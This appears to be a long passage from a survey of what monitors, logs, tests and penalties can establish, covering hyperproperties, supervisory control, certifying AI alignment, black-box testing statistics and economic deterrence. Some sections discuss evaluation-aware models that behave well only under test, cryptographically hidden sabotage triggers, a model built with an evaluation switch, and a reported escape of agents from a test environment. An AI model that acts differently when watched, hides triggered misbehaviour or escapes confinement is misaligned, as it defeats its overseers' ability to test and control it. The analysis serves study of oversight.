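Schneider's monitor also cannot enforce rules about secrets, for a different reason. Suppose a program holds a secret that is either 0 or 1, and in this run the secret is 1 and the program prints 1. The program might print 1 whatever the secret is, which reveals nothing, or it might print a copy of the secret, which reveals it completely. The run is identical in both cases, so a monitor that sees only this run cannot tell which program it is watching. To find the leak, someone has to compare this run with one in which the secret is 0.

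Computer scientists call rules that compare runs *hyperproperties*. One example is the requirement that an AI model behave the same way under test as in use. A monitor could watch every step of a test and a real task and find nothing wrong with either, because the violation is a difference in the model's behavior between the two.

A monitor can prevent leaks by enforcing a stricter rule that is a safety property. The ban on messages after reading a file is one such rule, but it also blocks harmless messages. Schneider points out that the strictest such rule forbids every run. Someone with the program's code can instead analyse all its possible runs, as compilers and theorem provers do. Schneider left open how much more a regulator could enforce that way. Rice's theorem limits any such analysis that has to work for every program.

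### When a log can answer a legal question

Investigators who read a log after the event face the same limit. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) describes two AI agents in one organisation. Agent A is allowed to read confidential documents about a deal, and agent B is allowed to message a trading desk, but information from the documents must not reach the desk. A log that lists each action, its time and whether it was permitted may be the same whether or not B's message drew on the documents.

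Janssen argues that a log can settle such a question only if it classifies the events in the law's terms and records the relation at issue. In this case, the log might mark the documents as confidential and the desk as barred from receiving them, and it must record whether the message derived from the documents. One log can be enough if software labels confidential data and keeps the label attached whenever an agent copies or reuses the data. But the label is lost if the information passes through a model's internal state, or if a person reads it on one screen and types it into another.

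The same applies to other findings. A log can establish that a human could have intervened only if it records who had authority to do so and how much time they had. A log of what the system did contains neither. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have both automatic event logging and effective human oversight, but Janssen argues that a firm could keep the logs and still be unable to show that oversight was possible.

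This criterion is little more than the two-world argument applied to logs. Whether the logs firms keep today lack this information is an empirical question. Janssen has designed an experiment in which three panels of experts try to answer the same questions from increasingly detailed records, but had reported no results by July 2026. A log that meets the criterion can still be incomplete or false.

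### Rules for events that the supervisor cannot see

Schneider's monitor observes every step it needs to check. In the late 1980s, control engineers worked out what happens when some steps are hidden. Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham modelled a process as a series of events, some of which a supervisor can block (such as a machine starting a job) and some of which it can't (such as the machine breaking down). Feng Lin and Wonham then considered events that the supervisor doesn't observe.

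Let K be the set of histories that a rule allows, including every earlier stage of each history. *A General Approach for Synthesis of Supervisors* (Yin and Lafortune, 2014) states the theorem that a supervisor can hold the process to exactly K if and only if K is controllable and observable. K is *controllable* if the process's history can leave K only through an event that the supervisor can block. K is *observable* if, whenever two histories in K look the same to the supervisor and the same event could follow either, the rule allows that event after both or after neither.

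This requirement is weaker than Kalman's observability, because the supervisor does not have to work out the state of the process. It has the same form as Alglave and Cousot's condition for a guard.

The condition fails in the following example. An AI system can load a permitted dataset or a forbidden one, but the supervisor sees only "load" in either case. The rule is that the system may publish its results after loading the permitted dataset but not after loading the forbidden one. The supervisor can block "publish" but not "load". The two histories look the same to the supervisor but require different decisions, so no supervisor can enforce exactly this rule. It can bar publication after any load, or it can require a log that names the dataset. If 99 of every 100 loads use the permitted dataset, barring publication blocks 99 legitimate publications for every forbidden one it prevents.

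If the supervisor can lock the forbidden dataset away, it can instead allow publication after every load, even though it still doesn't see which dataset the system has loaded. Locking the dataset away prevents all use of it, including private use that the rule allows, while barring publication permits private use of both datasets. Neither policy allows everything the other does, and combining their permissions would let the system publish forbidden data. When some events are hidden, there may be no single least restrictive way to enforce a rule.

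A supervisor can sometimes learn of a hidden event later. *On the history of diagnosability and opacity in discrete event systems* (Lafortune, Lin and Hadjicostis, 2018) calls a hidden event *diagnosable* if the supervisor can always detect it with certainty within some fixed number of further events. The idea comes from work in the 1990s on faults in heating systems, where a valve might stick while the only sensors measured water flow and pump pressure.

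In the dataset example, suppose that the owner of the forbidden data always sends an invoice within five events after the system loads it, and never sends one otherwise. Loading the data is then diagnosable, but the system may publish before the invoice arrives. Diagnosability lets a regulator punish a violation or limit further damage, but it doesn't guarantee prevention. A hidden event is not diagnosable if the process can run forever after it while producing the same signals as a history in which the event never happened.

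For a finite model, a computer can test for this by following two copies of the process side by side and looking for such a pair of histories. A model with 1,000 states has at most a million pairs of states to check. Schmidt's lecture notes on supervisory control give a similarly efficient test of observability. The obstacle is that models can be very large, since a system of 20 components with three states each can have about 3.5 billion states. Both tests are also meaningless unless the model describes the process correctly.

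### Certificates for AI systems

In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) argues that no procedure for certifying that an AI system is aligned on every possible input can be sound, complete and tractable, but that a procedure can have any two of these properties. A sound procedure never certifies a misaligned system, and a complete one certifies every aligned system. A procedure is tractable if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the system's size. For example, a procedure that refuses every system is sound and tractable, and one that certifies every system is complete and tractable.

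The impossibility follows from results about computation. For a common type of neural network, checking even simple properties is NP-complete, so no procedure can check them quickly in all cases unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt. For systems that can carry out any computation, Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that is both sound and complete, however long it runs. The claim that any two are possible therefore fails for those systems. Agarwal's example of a sound and complete procedure covers only networks of bounded size, and Agarwal notes that Rice's theorem also doesn't apply to language models with a fixed context window and limited numerical precision.

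Agarwal also argues that a fast procedure can try only finitely many inputs, and that an aligned system and a misaligned one may agree on all of them. This is consistent with Agarwal's definition of alignment, which depends only on what a system computes, because the two systems can still differ on untested inputs.

The weakness in Agarwal's argument is that Agarwal defines the procedure as receiving the system itself, including its parameters, but then reasons as if it could use only the system's answers. In Agarwal's illustration, each system has one parameter θ between 0 and 1, and outputs 1 for inputs above θ and 0 otherwise. A system counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Tests on inputs outside the range from 0.04 to 0.06 cannot distinguish a system with θ = 0.04 from one with θ = 0.06. But a regulator that can read θ only has to compare it with 0.05. A tester that can't read θ needs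 only one test, on the input 0.05, which produces a 1 exactly when θ is below 0.05. That test misclassifies only a system with θ at exactly 0.05.

So the second argument shows a limit of black-box testing, which matters most when nobody knows which inputs are decisive, as is usual with large AI systems. In that case, we need statistics to work out what a sample of tests can establish.

Agarwal's own experiment shows what inside access adds. It used a small network that should output at least 0.5 everywhere in a certain region. A method used the network's weights to calculate a lower limit on its output across a whole area. The method certified areas covering up to 49% of the region, each containing infinitely many inputs, without testing them one by one. It could not certify the whole region. Agarwal takes this as a loss of completeness, but the network was right on only 95% of a grid of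 test points. It may have broken the requirement somewhere in the region, in which case the method was correct not to certify all of it.

### Systems that change themselves

A certificate covers the system as it was when the regulator certified it. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) asks whether a regulator can know in advance that a system will remain safe after rewriting itself. In the paper's model, a fixed procedure turns each program into its next version. Gumbau Mezquita proves that, for a broad class of such procedures, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its safety status will stay the same, meaning that it is either safe both before and after the change or unsafe both times. The result is another application of Rice's theorem.

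Gumbau Mezquita then concludes that no algorithm can predict whether the next version will be safe, even when the regulator knows that the current one is. The paper's own example is a counterexample. In it, a program is "safe" if it gives an answer for every input, and each change produces a version that answers at most one input. The next version is therefore always unsafe, so an algorithm that always predicts "unsafe" is always right. The original question was undecidable only because the regulator might not know whether the current version was safe, but here the regulator does know.

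No general method can determine in advance, for every self-modifying system, whether the next version will be safe. Suppose a program is safe if it outputs 0 on input 0, and that after each change the new version treats each input n as the old version treated n + 1. The next version is then safe only if the current one outputs 0 on input 1. Knowing what the current version does on input 0 does not help determine this, and no algorithm can determine it for every program.

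A system can keep changing indefinitely and remain safe if every change open to it preserves safety, contrary to Gumbau Mezquita's further claim that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate. For example, an agent could revise its chess strategy every day without ever becoming able to send email, provided it cannot rewrite the gate that controls email. According to the paper itself, restricting a system's changes in this way avoids the theorem but somewhat limits the system's ability to improve.

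The regulator can also require the system to supply a proof of safety with each change. Checking a proof can be quick even when finding it was hard, but the regulator will have to refuse safe changes whose proofs are too long or don't exist. Proof checking also weakens another of Gumbau Mezquita's arguments, that any supervisor able to verify a general AI must be a general AI too, and so needs its own supervisor, and so on without end. A program that checks proofs can be far simpler than the system that writes them, and it doesn't need to rewrite itself.

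When no proof is available in advance, the regulator can stop the system after each change and examine the new version before letting it run. If the system keeps running, each new version acts without a certificate until the examination ends.

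## Results from statistics on what testing can establish

A regulator that cannot prove a system safe can still test it on a sample of inputs and count the failures. The rarer the failures, the larger the sample must be. Suppose a system misbehaves on one test input in 1,000 and the tester picks inputs at random. Finding the first failure takes 1,000 tests on average, but may take many more. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates that the tester needs 2,996 tests for a 95% chance of finding at least one failure, and 4,606 for 99%.

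If a system misbehaves on a share ε of test inputs, the chance that m random tests all miss the misbehavior is (1 − ε)ᵐ, which falls to 5% when m is about 3/ε. Testing is therefore limited by its cost, which grows as 1/ε. If the system fails on one input in a million, it takes about 3 million tests to have a 95% chance of finding a failure. At 10 cents each, those tests cost $300,000, which a large AI company can easily afford if software can score the answers.

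If m random tests produce no failures, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/m. Establishing the same bound takes more tests if the system does fail occasionally. According to a formula in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), it takes about 7,700 random tests to show that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses if its true rate is once in 2,000. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that evaluation sets usually contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while language models in use answer billions a day. Finding no failures in 3,000 tests is compatible with almost a million failures in a billion queries.

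### When tests do not resemble real use

These figures describe the failure rate among test inputs, but harm depends on the failure rate in real use. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car whose tests include very little snow and whose owner lives where it snows all the time. Let δ now be the share of real use on which the system misbehaves (it no longer stands for the distance between signals), and let L be the extra loss on those inputs. Srivastava proves that after m random tests, any estimate of the risk in real use has a worst-case expected error of at least

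(δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ.

The proof compares two cars that behave identically except in snow, where one is safe and the other always fails. A test drive can tell them apart only if it snows. The probability that it snows on none of m drives is (1 − ε)ᵐ, and in that case the tester has the same record for both cars. If the two cars are equally likely, the tester's estimate is closer to the wrong car's risk with probability at least (1 − ε)ᵐ/2. The two risks are δL apart, so the error is then at least δL/2. Multiplying the probability by the error bounds the average expected error over the two cars. The larger of the two expected errors is at least this average, so the bound applies to it too.

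Suppose it snows on one test drive in 10,000 (ε = 0.0001) and on a fifth of customers' trips (δ = 0.2), and L is 1. The true risk is then either 0 or 0.2.

| Random test drives | Chance that none meets snow | Lower bound on expected error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90% | 0.045 |
| 10,000 | 37% | 0.018 |
| 30,000 | 5% | 0.0025 |

Srivastava's bound could be twice as large. An estimate's errors for the two cars always add up to at least δL, so Le Cam's method, in the form given earlier, yields (δL/2)(1 − ε)ᵐ, or about 0.09 after 1,000 drives. The tester does best by reporting 0.2 after a failure and 0.095 otherwise, which gives an expected error of 0.095 for either car. Someone with no test results could guess 0.1 and be wrong by 0.1 for either car, so the 1,000 drives reduce the expected error by only about 0.005.

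They are so uninformative because of the gap between ε and δ. If the tester draws 1,000 drives at random from customers' trips, about 200 involve snow, and the average result has an expected error of at most 0.016, whatever the true risk. But before a product goes on sale, there may be no customer trips to draw from.

### Testers who choose their questions

A tester who suspects that snow is a problem will go and drive in snow, and a handful of trips will settle the matter. Srivastava has a second theorem for testers who choose each question in light of the answers so far. It scatters the bad inputs at random, so that each new question has a chance of ε of hitting one, however cleverly the tester picks it. The lower bound on the error is then

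(εL/4)(1 − mε).

This bound is much weaker because it involves ε, not δ. Random scattering hides the bad inputs from users as well as from the tester, so on average users meet them only a share ε of the time. With the numbers from the snow example, the bound is about 0.00002, some 2,000 times smaller than before. It doesn't show that a system can pass a well-chosen set of questions and then fail often in use. That would require something about real use to lead to the bad inputs when the tester's search does not.

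Testing can miss a failure that occurs only in snow simply because nobody on the test team thought of snow. Srivastava also shows that, under standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions, a model can misbehave on every input in real use even though no practical amount of black-box testing can distinguish it from a safe model. The result assumes that the tester cannot compute the hidden check that triggers the misbehaviour. Ordinary users could not produce the triggering inputs by accident, so the result applies to sabotage.

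### Getting more out of each test

A single test normally records only whether the model misbehaved. Jones and colleagues instead measured how likely each query was to produce the misbehaviour. This probability is often above zero even for queries that the model almost always refuses. They measured how quickly the risk rose among the ten riskiest queries in a small test set, then extended that trend to predict the risk of the riskiest query in a much larger set. They used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the truth. When they forecast the risk of the single riskiest query, they made the dangerous error of underestimating it 34% of the time.

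The method avoids the 1/ε testing requirement when risk rises smoothly from one query to the next. It also assumes that test queries and real ones come from the same source. It would not help with Srivastava's two cars, because the unsafe car is exactly as safe as the other on a dry road, so the dry drives show no trend to extrapolate.

Srivastava argues that inside access removes the 1/ε price. The evaluator in this theorem has a probe, a detector that reads the model's internal activity and reports whether the hidden condition is on. If the probe catches a share α₁ of bad inputs and clears a share α₀ of harmless ones, its quality is γ = α₀ + α₁ − 1. To estimate the risk to within r with probability 1 − η, the theorem requires

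18 ln(12/η) / (γ²r²)

samples, a number that doesn't depend on ε. With a probe that is right 90% of the time on both kinds of input, a tolerance of 0.05 and 95% confidence, this comes to about 61,700.

But the evaluator gets that many inputs from real use, plus the same number of test inputs, while Srivastava's black-box testers get none from real use. A black-box tester with 738 inputs from real use could get the same guarantee by running the model on them, scoring the answers and taking the average. So the theorem doesn't isolate what inside access adds, and most of the advantage it describes comes from the real inputs. The probe saves the work of scoring answers to real inputs, which may be considerable.

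Another problem with the theorem is that it estimates how harmful the misbehaviour is from the test inputs, where misbehaviour is rare. With ε = 0.0001, about six of the 61,700 test inputs are bad, while the probe raises about 6,200 false alarms. Srivastava's formula for correcting for false alarms is wrong, and here it would put the average loss on bad inputs at about 0.001 when it is really 1.

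There is better evidence that access to a model's internals can reduce the amount of testing needed. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that pauses a language model at intervals as it writes its answers, uses its internal activity to judge which unfinished answers are heading towards a rare failure, and devotes more of the remaining sampling to those. In safety tests on small and large models, this method estimated how often rare failures occur more efficiently and reliably than random sampling. The tester still has to know which failure to look for.

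### Systems that can recognise a test

Everything so far assumes that a system responds to an input the same way in a test as in real use. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) drops this assumption. In the paper's sense, a system is *evaluation-aware* if its behaviour depends on any cue that carries information about whether it is being tested. This doesn't require intent, so a model that has come to rely on some feature common in tests also counts.

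Santos-Grueiro's theorem assumes that the tests cover only finitely many interactions, that systems can respond to the cue, and that two systems with different aims behave identically in the tests and differently elsewhere. Such tests can't tell the two systems apart. Passing shows only that a system belongs to a class of systems that behave alike in tests, some of which may be unsafe. Santos-Grueiro calls this *normative indistinguishability*. The conclusion follows almost immediately from the assumption that such a pair exists, so how worrying the theorem is depends on how realistic that assumption is. In Srivastava's terms, ε is zero, so the factor (1 − ε)ᵐ stays at 1 and more tests of the same kind don't reduce the error.

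A simulation in the paper has an agent cross a grid with patches of lava. Every test layout has guardrails around the bridge, but in real use the guardrails are present only half the time. One agent always avoids the lava, while the other takes a risky shortcut when it sees few guardrails. Over 100,000 test runs each, the first failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In real use, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.4%. A few test layouts without guardrails would almost certainly have exposed the second agent, but 100,000 more with guardrails would not.

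Santos-Grueiro also gives a small demonstration with a modified version of Llama-3.2-3B, a Meta language model with about 3 billion parameters. The model gives one harmless label when its instructions state, in a fixed wording, that it is being evaluated, and another when they state that it is in ordinary use. With the original wording, it gave the right label every time on new questions. When Santos-Grueiro reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, the model gave the right label in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases, and two-thirds of its answers contained neither label.

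Santos-Grueiro takes this to mean that good behaviour under a standard test cue is weak evidence about behaviour under a slightly different one. However, the rewording seems mostly to have stopped the switch from working. The model gave the label for ordinary use in none of the 1,440 cases where the reworded instructions described an evaluation, and in only one of the 1,440 where they described ordinary use. The demonstration shows that somebody can build a model with such a switch, but not that ordinary training produces one. A small model's trouble with rewording also gives little reassurance about current models, which often recognise tests without being told.

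The two-world argument also limits the model, because a model that cannot tell tests from real use has to behave the same way in both. Suppose that tests and real cases are equally common, and that the best possible guess based on everything the model receives identifies the setting correctly 55% of the time. The probability of any given behaviour can then differ by at most 10 percentage points between tests and real use, so a behaviour that occurs in 30% of real cases will occur in at least 20% of tests. Santos-Grueiro proves a looser bound on this difference, √(2I), where I is the information that the cues carry about the setting. Realistic tests are therefore good at catching common misbehaviour. But the same model could completely hide any behaviour that occurs in less than 10% of real cases, and the most serious harms may well be rarer than that.

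### Failures nobody thought to test for

Yampolskiy (2024) claims in *On monitorability of AI* that some capabilities of advanced AI are impossible to predict reliably before they appear. The article gives about a dozen arguments, from slow human reactions to undetectable sabotage, but no single proof. The argument most relevant to testing concerns *emergent* capabilities, which a system develops without anyone planning them. Yampolskiy's example is GPT-4, an OpenAI model that could write programs and play chess without specific training in either.

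Critics of the idea reply that smaller models already had the beginnings of these abilities. If so, a tester could have watched them grow. Yampolskiy answers that this doesn't help with capabilities that nobody tests for. That is true, but it doesn't show that detection is impossible, since a capability that nobody looked for may have been easy to find. Yampolskiy also defines emergent properties as undetectable in advance, which leaves open whether any real capability fits the definition. And the article counts a system as highly monitorable only if predictions are accurate for every input, a standard that few monitored systems of any kind would meet. It suggests that some monitoring remains possible, including with tools that search for new capabilities instead of checking a fixed list.

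Statistics can also be used to estimate the chance of failures that nobody has imagined. Ecologists have a similar problem when they estimate how likely the next animal they catch is to belong to a new species. The standard method, the *Good–Turing estimate*, uses the share of the catch made up of species caught exactly once. If 20 kinds of failure each appeared exactly once in 1,000 test sessions, the chance that the next session produces a new kind is about 2%.

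A developer will want to keep checking the upper limit on the probability of unknown unknowns and stop testing when it is low enough. Doing this with an ordinary 95% limit is a mistake, because each check is another chance for the limit to be too low by luck. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) constructs a limit that holds across all checks simultaneously with the chosen confidence, so the developer can stop whenever it falls below a threshold. On records of real sessions with coding agents, this limit was tighter than a Good–Turing limit that is valid for only one check.

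This answers part of Yampolskiy's worry, because it estimates a limit on how often new kinds of failure occur without anyone having to foresee them. But it doesn't measure how severe they are. A limit of 1 in 10,000 allows up to 100 sessions with a new kind of failure in every million, and one of those could be a disaster. Li and colleagues' method also requires inputs drawn from real use, or a known difference between test inputs and real ones, and some way of recognising a failure when it happens. The count would miss any capability that the system doesn't reveal during the test sessions.

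### Whether regulators can rely on tests before release

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) argues that regulators cannot approve AI systems before release the way they approve cars and drugs. A car that protects its passengers in a crash at 50 km/h will also protect them at 30 km/h, because physics relates speed to force. The crash test therefore covers many crashes that nobody has staged. Deep learning, the method behind current AI models, finds whatever patterns work, and no comparable theory connects a model's behaviour on one input to its behaviour on another.

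Stanovsky and colleagues give the example of a talking toy that must refuse dangerous requests. In a set of six test questions, every dangerous one contains the word "help" and no safe one does. A toy that refuses every request containing "help" gets full marks, but would answer a child who says "provide instructions for building a bomb". They conclude that high-risk uses should always have a human in charge, however well a model scores, and that low-risk products should carry warning labels.

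Testing a random sample can show that a model's failure rate is probably low, without a causal theory of how the model works. If a toy answers 3,000 requests drawn at random from those that children actually make, and every answer is acceptable, its failure rate on such requests is probably below 1 in 1,000, whatever patterns it uses. Stanovsky and colleagues therefore go too far in claiming that nobody can be certain about a model to any extent. They are replying to the objection that cars and drugs are uncertain too, and argue that when a car or a drug causes harm, scientists can correct the theory behind the tests, whereas deep learning has no such theory. A theory might still help predict what the toy will do if children start asking about something new, because the sample's result applies only to the mix of requests it was drawn from.

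The objection to tests built from real user requests is more convincing, because developers may keep changing a model until it passes. If each unsafe version has a 5% chance of passing by luck, a developer who tries 20 has about a 64% chance that at least one passes. The remedy is to test the final version once more on questions the developer has never seen.

Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*, reject probabilistic assurance. To call a program secure is to claim that no attack on it exists. No finite number of failed attacks can prove that claim, although a single successful one disproves it. They conclude that only a proof gives assurance and that assurance has no degrees. As an example, they cite the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 from a confined test environment that the company had tested and validated. They concede that even a proof moves the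 risk elsewhere without removing it. Under their definition, a regulator cannot distinguish a system that has passed ten tests from one that has passed ten million. Their objection to probabilistic assurance is reasonable for security, however, because an attacker searches for the one input in a billion that works, so its rarity in a random sample offers little protection.

Outside security, engineers usually accept an upper bound on the failure rate. According to *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025), safety-critical software that runs on demand typically has to handle a set number of random demands without failing. The paper describes a rule for software that has failed and been fixed, which keeps the failure in the count and assumes that the fix changed nothing. This is more cautious than restarting the count from zero.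 An assessor who begins by treating every failure rate as equally likely, and wants to be 99% sure that the next 100 demands will succeed, needs about 9,900 successes with no failures, or about 19,850 with one failure in the count.

*Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (2025) proposes the same kind of standard for robots and self-driving cars, in which developers prove an upper limit on the remaining risk and then work to lower it. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, find that established reliability methods, such as stating the conditions under which a system should work and monitoring it in the field, give a usable foundation for AI. They add that AI systems are changing so fast that they urgently need new measurements and safeguards.

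Any such figure must also reflect doubts about the tests themselves. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) recommends using a probability to express how strongly the evidence supports a claim such as "deploying this system does not pose an unacceptable cyber risk". If an evaluator is only 80% sure that a system behaves in use as it does in tests, passing more of the same tests cannot by itself justify more than 80% confidence in the claim.

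## Results from economics on penalties for hidden conduct

A regulator that misses most violations can still deter them if the penalty for the ones it catches is large enough. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, a reprint of an article from 1968, analyses crime as economists analyse any other choice: people break a rule when they expect to do better by breaking it. Offenders who care only about the average result, and not about the risk, will comply if

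p × f ≥ g,

where p is now the probability of detection, f is the fine and g is the gain from the violation.

Suppose a chemical firm can save $10 million by dumping its waste, and the regulator detects 5% of dumping. To deter the firm, the fine has to be at least $200 million. A firm worth $100 million can't pay that much, so the regulator has to detect at least 10% of its dumping. If the regulator never detects dumping, no fine will deter it, because the expected fine is zero.

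Becker points out that detection costs money, while a fine only transfers it. If offenders are indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy is therefore to catch very few of them and fine those enormously. Offenders usually have too little wealth to pay such fines. In the auditing scheme that Warren and Wilkening sketch for their factory, the agency can only confiscate the profits of a factory it catches. If clean production earns 10 and dirty production earns 12.5, the agency has to catch at least 20% of dirty production to deter it.

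Becker also cites data from US states in which seven serious crimes usually responded more to the probability of conviction than to the severity of punishment. In Becker's model this implies that offenders prefer risk, which is a reason to spend more on detection. Companies may respond differently from the people who commit these crimes, though.

The formula assumes that only the regulator controls the chance of detection, but a firm can pay to hide its conduct. Suppose that every $2 million the chemical firm spends on concealment halves the chance of detection. Facing a fine of $200 million, it does best to spend $4 million, which cuts the chance from 5% to 1.25% and the expected fine to $2.5 million. This leaves it $3.5 million better off than if it had complied. Deterring it would take a fine of $640 million. If the firm can pay only $100 million, the chance of detection before any concealment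 must be 32%, rather than the 10% that would be enough if it couldn't conceal. A larger fine also increases the incentive to conceal, which worsens the regulator's information.

### Why inspectors and firms both randomise

So far the detection rate has been fixed, but an agency chooses how often to inspect based on what it expects firms to do. Suppose an inspection costs $1 million, always finds dumping, and lets the agency prevent $20 million of harm. Dumping still saves the firm $10 million, and the fine is $100 million.

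| | Firm complies | Firm dumps |
|---|---|---|
| Agency inspects | Agency −1, firm 0 | Agency −1, firm −90 |
| Agency stays away | Agency 0, firm 0 | Agency −20, firm +10 |

If the agency always inspected, the firm would always comply, and the inspections would waste money. If the agency therefore stopped inspecting, the firm would start dumping, and inspections would be worthwhile again. The only stable outcome is for each side to act at random, with odds that leave the other indifferent between its options. The agency inspects 10% of the time, which makes the firm's expected fine equal to its gain from dumping. The firm dumps 5% of the time, which makes the expected harm from not inspecting equal to the cost of an inspection.

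In this game a higher fine doesn't reduce dumping. If the fine doubles to $200 million, the agency needs to inspect only 5% of the time to keep the firm indifferent, and the firm still dumps 5% of the time. Cheaper inspections do reduce dumping. If an inspection costs $500,000, the rate of dumping falls to 2.5%.

The agency can do much better if it commits in advance to inspecting slightly more than 10% of the time, whatever it believes about the firm. The firm then always complies, and the agency spends about $100,000 per period on average, compared with an expected loss of $1 million in the original game. The commitment is hard to keep because every inspection of a firm that is known to comply looks like a waste. Choosing whom to inspect by lottery can help, and economists have tried randomised audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat.

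### Signals that conduct affects only slightly

A regulator can deter misconduct it cannot prove in any single case. Suppose a sensor near a plant sounds an alarm in 12% of months when the plant is careless and in 10% of months when it is careful. Carelessness saves the plant $10,000 a month. A fine of $500,000 for every alarm removes the incentive, because the two-percentage-point increase in alarms costs a careless plant an average of $10,000 a month.

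More generally, let δ again be the total variation distance, here between the distribution of signals after compliance and the distribution after a violation. If no fine can exceed F, the expected fine for a violation can exceed the expected fine for compliance by at most δF, so deterrence requires δF to be at least g. If the only signal is whether the regulator detects a violation, and the regulator never accuses a compliant firm, δ equals the probability of detection and this is Becker's condition. When δ is zero, no system of fines gives the firm a reason to comply, just as no rule could separate two worlds with identical signals.

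A regulator that relies on a poor signal punishes innocent firms too. In the sensor example, a careful plant pays $50,000 a month on average. The regulator could return this as a fixed monthly payment without changing the plant's incentives, but the plant would still lose $450,000 in a month with an alarm, and a small firm might not survive two such months in a row.

Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, works out how best to use signals when the party whose conduct is hidden dislikes risk. In the model, an owner hires a worker and sees the result of the work but not the effort. A fixed wage gives the worker no reason to try, while a wage that depends on the result exposes the worker's income to bad luck, so the best contract is a compromise between the two. In one example, a repairman's effort determines how long a machine tends to run before it breaks. The best contract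 based on running time alone gets half as much effort as one that could specify effort directly.

Holmstrom then asks when the owner should also use a second signal. Let x be the result, y the extra signal and e the worker's effort. The signal is worthless exactly when the joint probability of x and y can be written as

g(x, y) × h(x, e).

In that case, y contains no information about effort beyond what x provides. If the probability can't be written this way, some contract that uses y leaves both the owner and the worker better off. Even a very noisy signal can have some value, provided it costs nothing to collect and use.

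Information about luck can also be a useful signal. Suppose the machine may break because of a part that the repairman doesn't maintain. For any given running time, the best contract pays him more if that part caused the breakdown. A regulator of polluted rivers might use rainfall records in the same way, to avoid fining farms for pollution caused by a storm.

Holmstrom's result doesn't determine how much a signal is worth, and even perfect observation is sometimes worth almost nothing. Harris and Raviv (1979) found that monitoring conduct brings no gain when the worker is indifferent to risk, because the worker can bear the full consequences of the result. A regulator can do the equivalent by making firms liable for all the harm they cause, but this again fails if they can't pay. Holmstrom's model also has only one kind of effort. When a worker has several tasks, rewarding one can draw effort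 away from the rest.

When signals about conduct are expensive, Holmstrom suggests collecting them only after a bad result, or only at random. If a check reveals conduct perfectly and the penalty is unlimited, an arbitrarily small chance of a check is enough to deter misconduct.

### Charging every polluter for the total

A gauge downstream of two factories can't show how much each one leaks if both leaks shrink at the same rate. Farms that drain into one river present the same problem on a larger scale, and rain makes it worse. In *Uncertainty and Incentives for Nonpoint Pollution Control* (1985; journal version 1988), Segerson found a way to control such pollution without working out who caused it. Under what economists call an *ambient tax*, the regulator measures the total pollution and charges every suspected polluter as if that polluter had caused all of it.

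Suppose each of five firms gains 10e − e²/2 from emitting e units, and each unit does damage of 2. With no regulation, each firm emits 10 units, which maximizes its gain. Together the firms gain 250 and do damage of 100, for a net benefit of 150. Suppose the regulator then charges each firm 2 for every unit in the river, whichever firm emitted it. One more unit from a firm raises its gain by 10 − e and its charge by 2, so it stops at e = 8. The total gain is then 240 and the damage 80, for a net benefit of 160, which is the highest possible. To set this charge, the regulator needs to know only the damage per unit, and doesn't have to observe any firm's emissions.

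The problem is how much the firms pay. The river contains 40 units, so each firm pays 80 and the five together pay 400, which is five times the damage. A firm that gains only 48 from its emissions would rather close. A fixed rebate of 64 per firm reduces the total paid to 80 and does not change the firms' incentives, because a firm's rebate does not depend on its emissions. The regulator could also charge only for units above a threshold of 40, so that nobody pays anything at the efficient level. But to set that threshold, it must know the efficient total, and therefore the firms' gains.

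The tax bill may matter less than it seems. *Nonpoint source pollution taxes and excessive tax burden* considers firms that adjust their emissions to influence the tax rate the regulator sets. Under plausible conditions, these firms pay less in total under an ambient tax than they would if the regulator taxed each firm on its own emissions.

Segerson also proposed a fixed penalty that every firm pays if the total exceeds a target, alone or combined with the tax. It requires no payments for clean water, but it can leave firms stuck at a high level of pollution. Suppose each of the five firms pays 40 if the total is above 40. If all five emit 8, none has a reason to emit more. But if all five emit 10, none has a reason to cut back, because a single firm could bring the total down to 40 only by emitting nothing. Another proposal, which Alpízar (2004) attributes to Anastasios Xepapadeas, is to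 fine one suspect chosen at random when pollution is too high, whether or not that suspect polluted.

### Ambient taxes in the laboratory

Few governments have based penalties on the overall quality of a river, so most of the evidence comes from experiments in which students act as firms. In *Experimental Evidence on Policy Approaches That Link Agricultural Subsidies to Water Quality*, Palm-Forster, Suter and Messer put 156 undergraduates into groups of six. In each of 20 rounds, the students chose how intensively to farm and whether to buy a technology that halved their emissions. They could not talk to each other, and their earnings depended on their choices.

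Every group faced four policies for five rounds each. The first attached no consequences to pollution. The second was an ambient tax on each unit of the group's total pollution above 18, the efficient level. The third gave every student a subsidy and reduced it at the same rate as the tax until it ran out. The fourth did the same but exempted anyone who bought the clean technology from the reductions.

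| Policy | Average group pollution | Share buying the clean technology | Share of the possible social gain achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.2 | 3% | 6% |
| Ambient tax | 19.5 | 9% | 75% |
| Subsidy cut | 19.7 | 7% | 77% |
| Subsidy cut with exemption | 20.0 | 50% | 38% |

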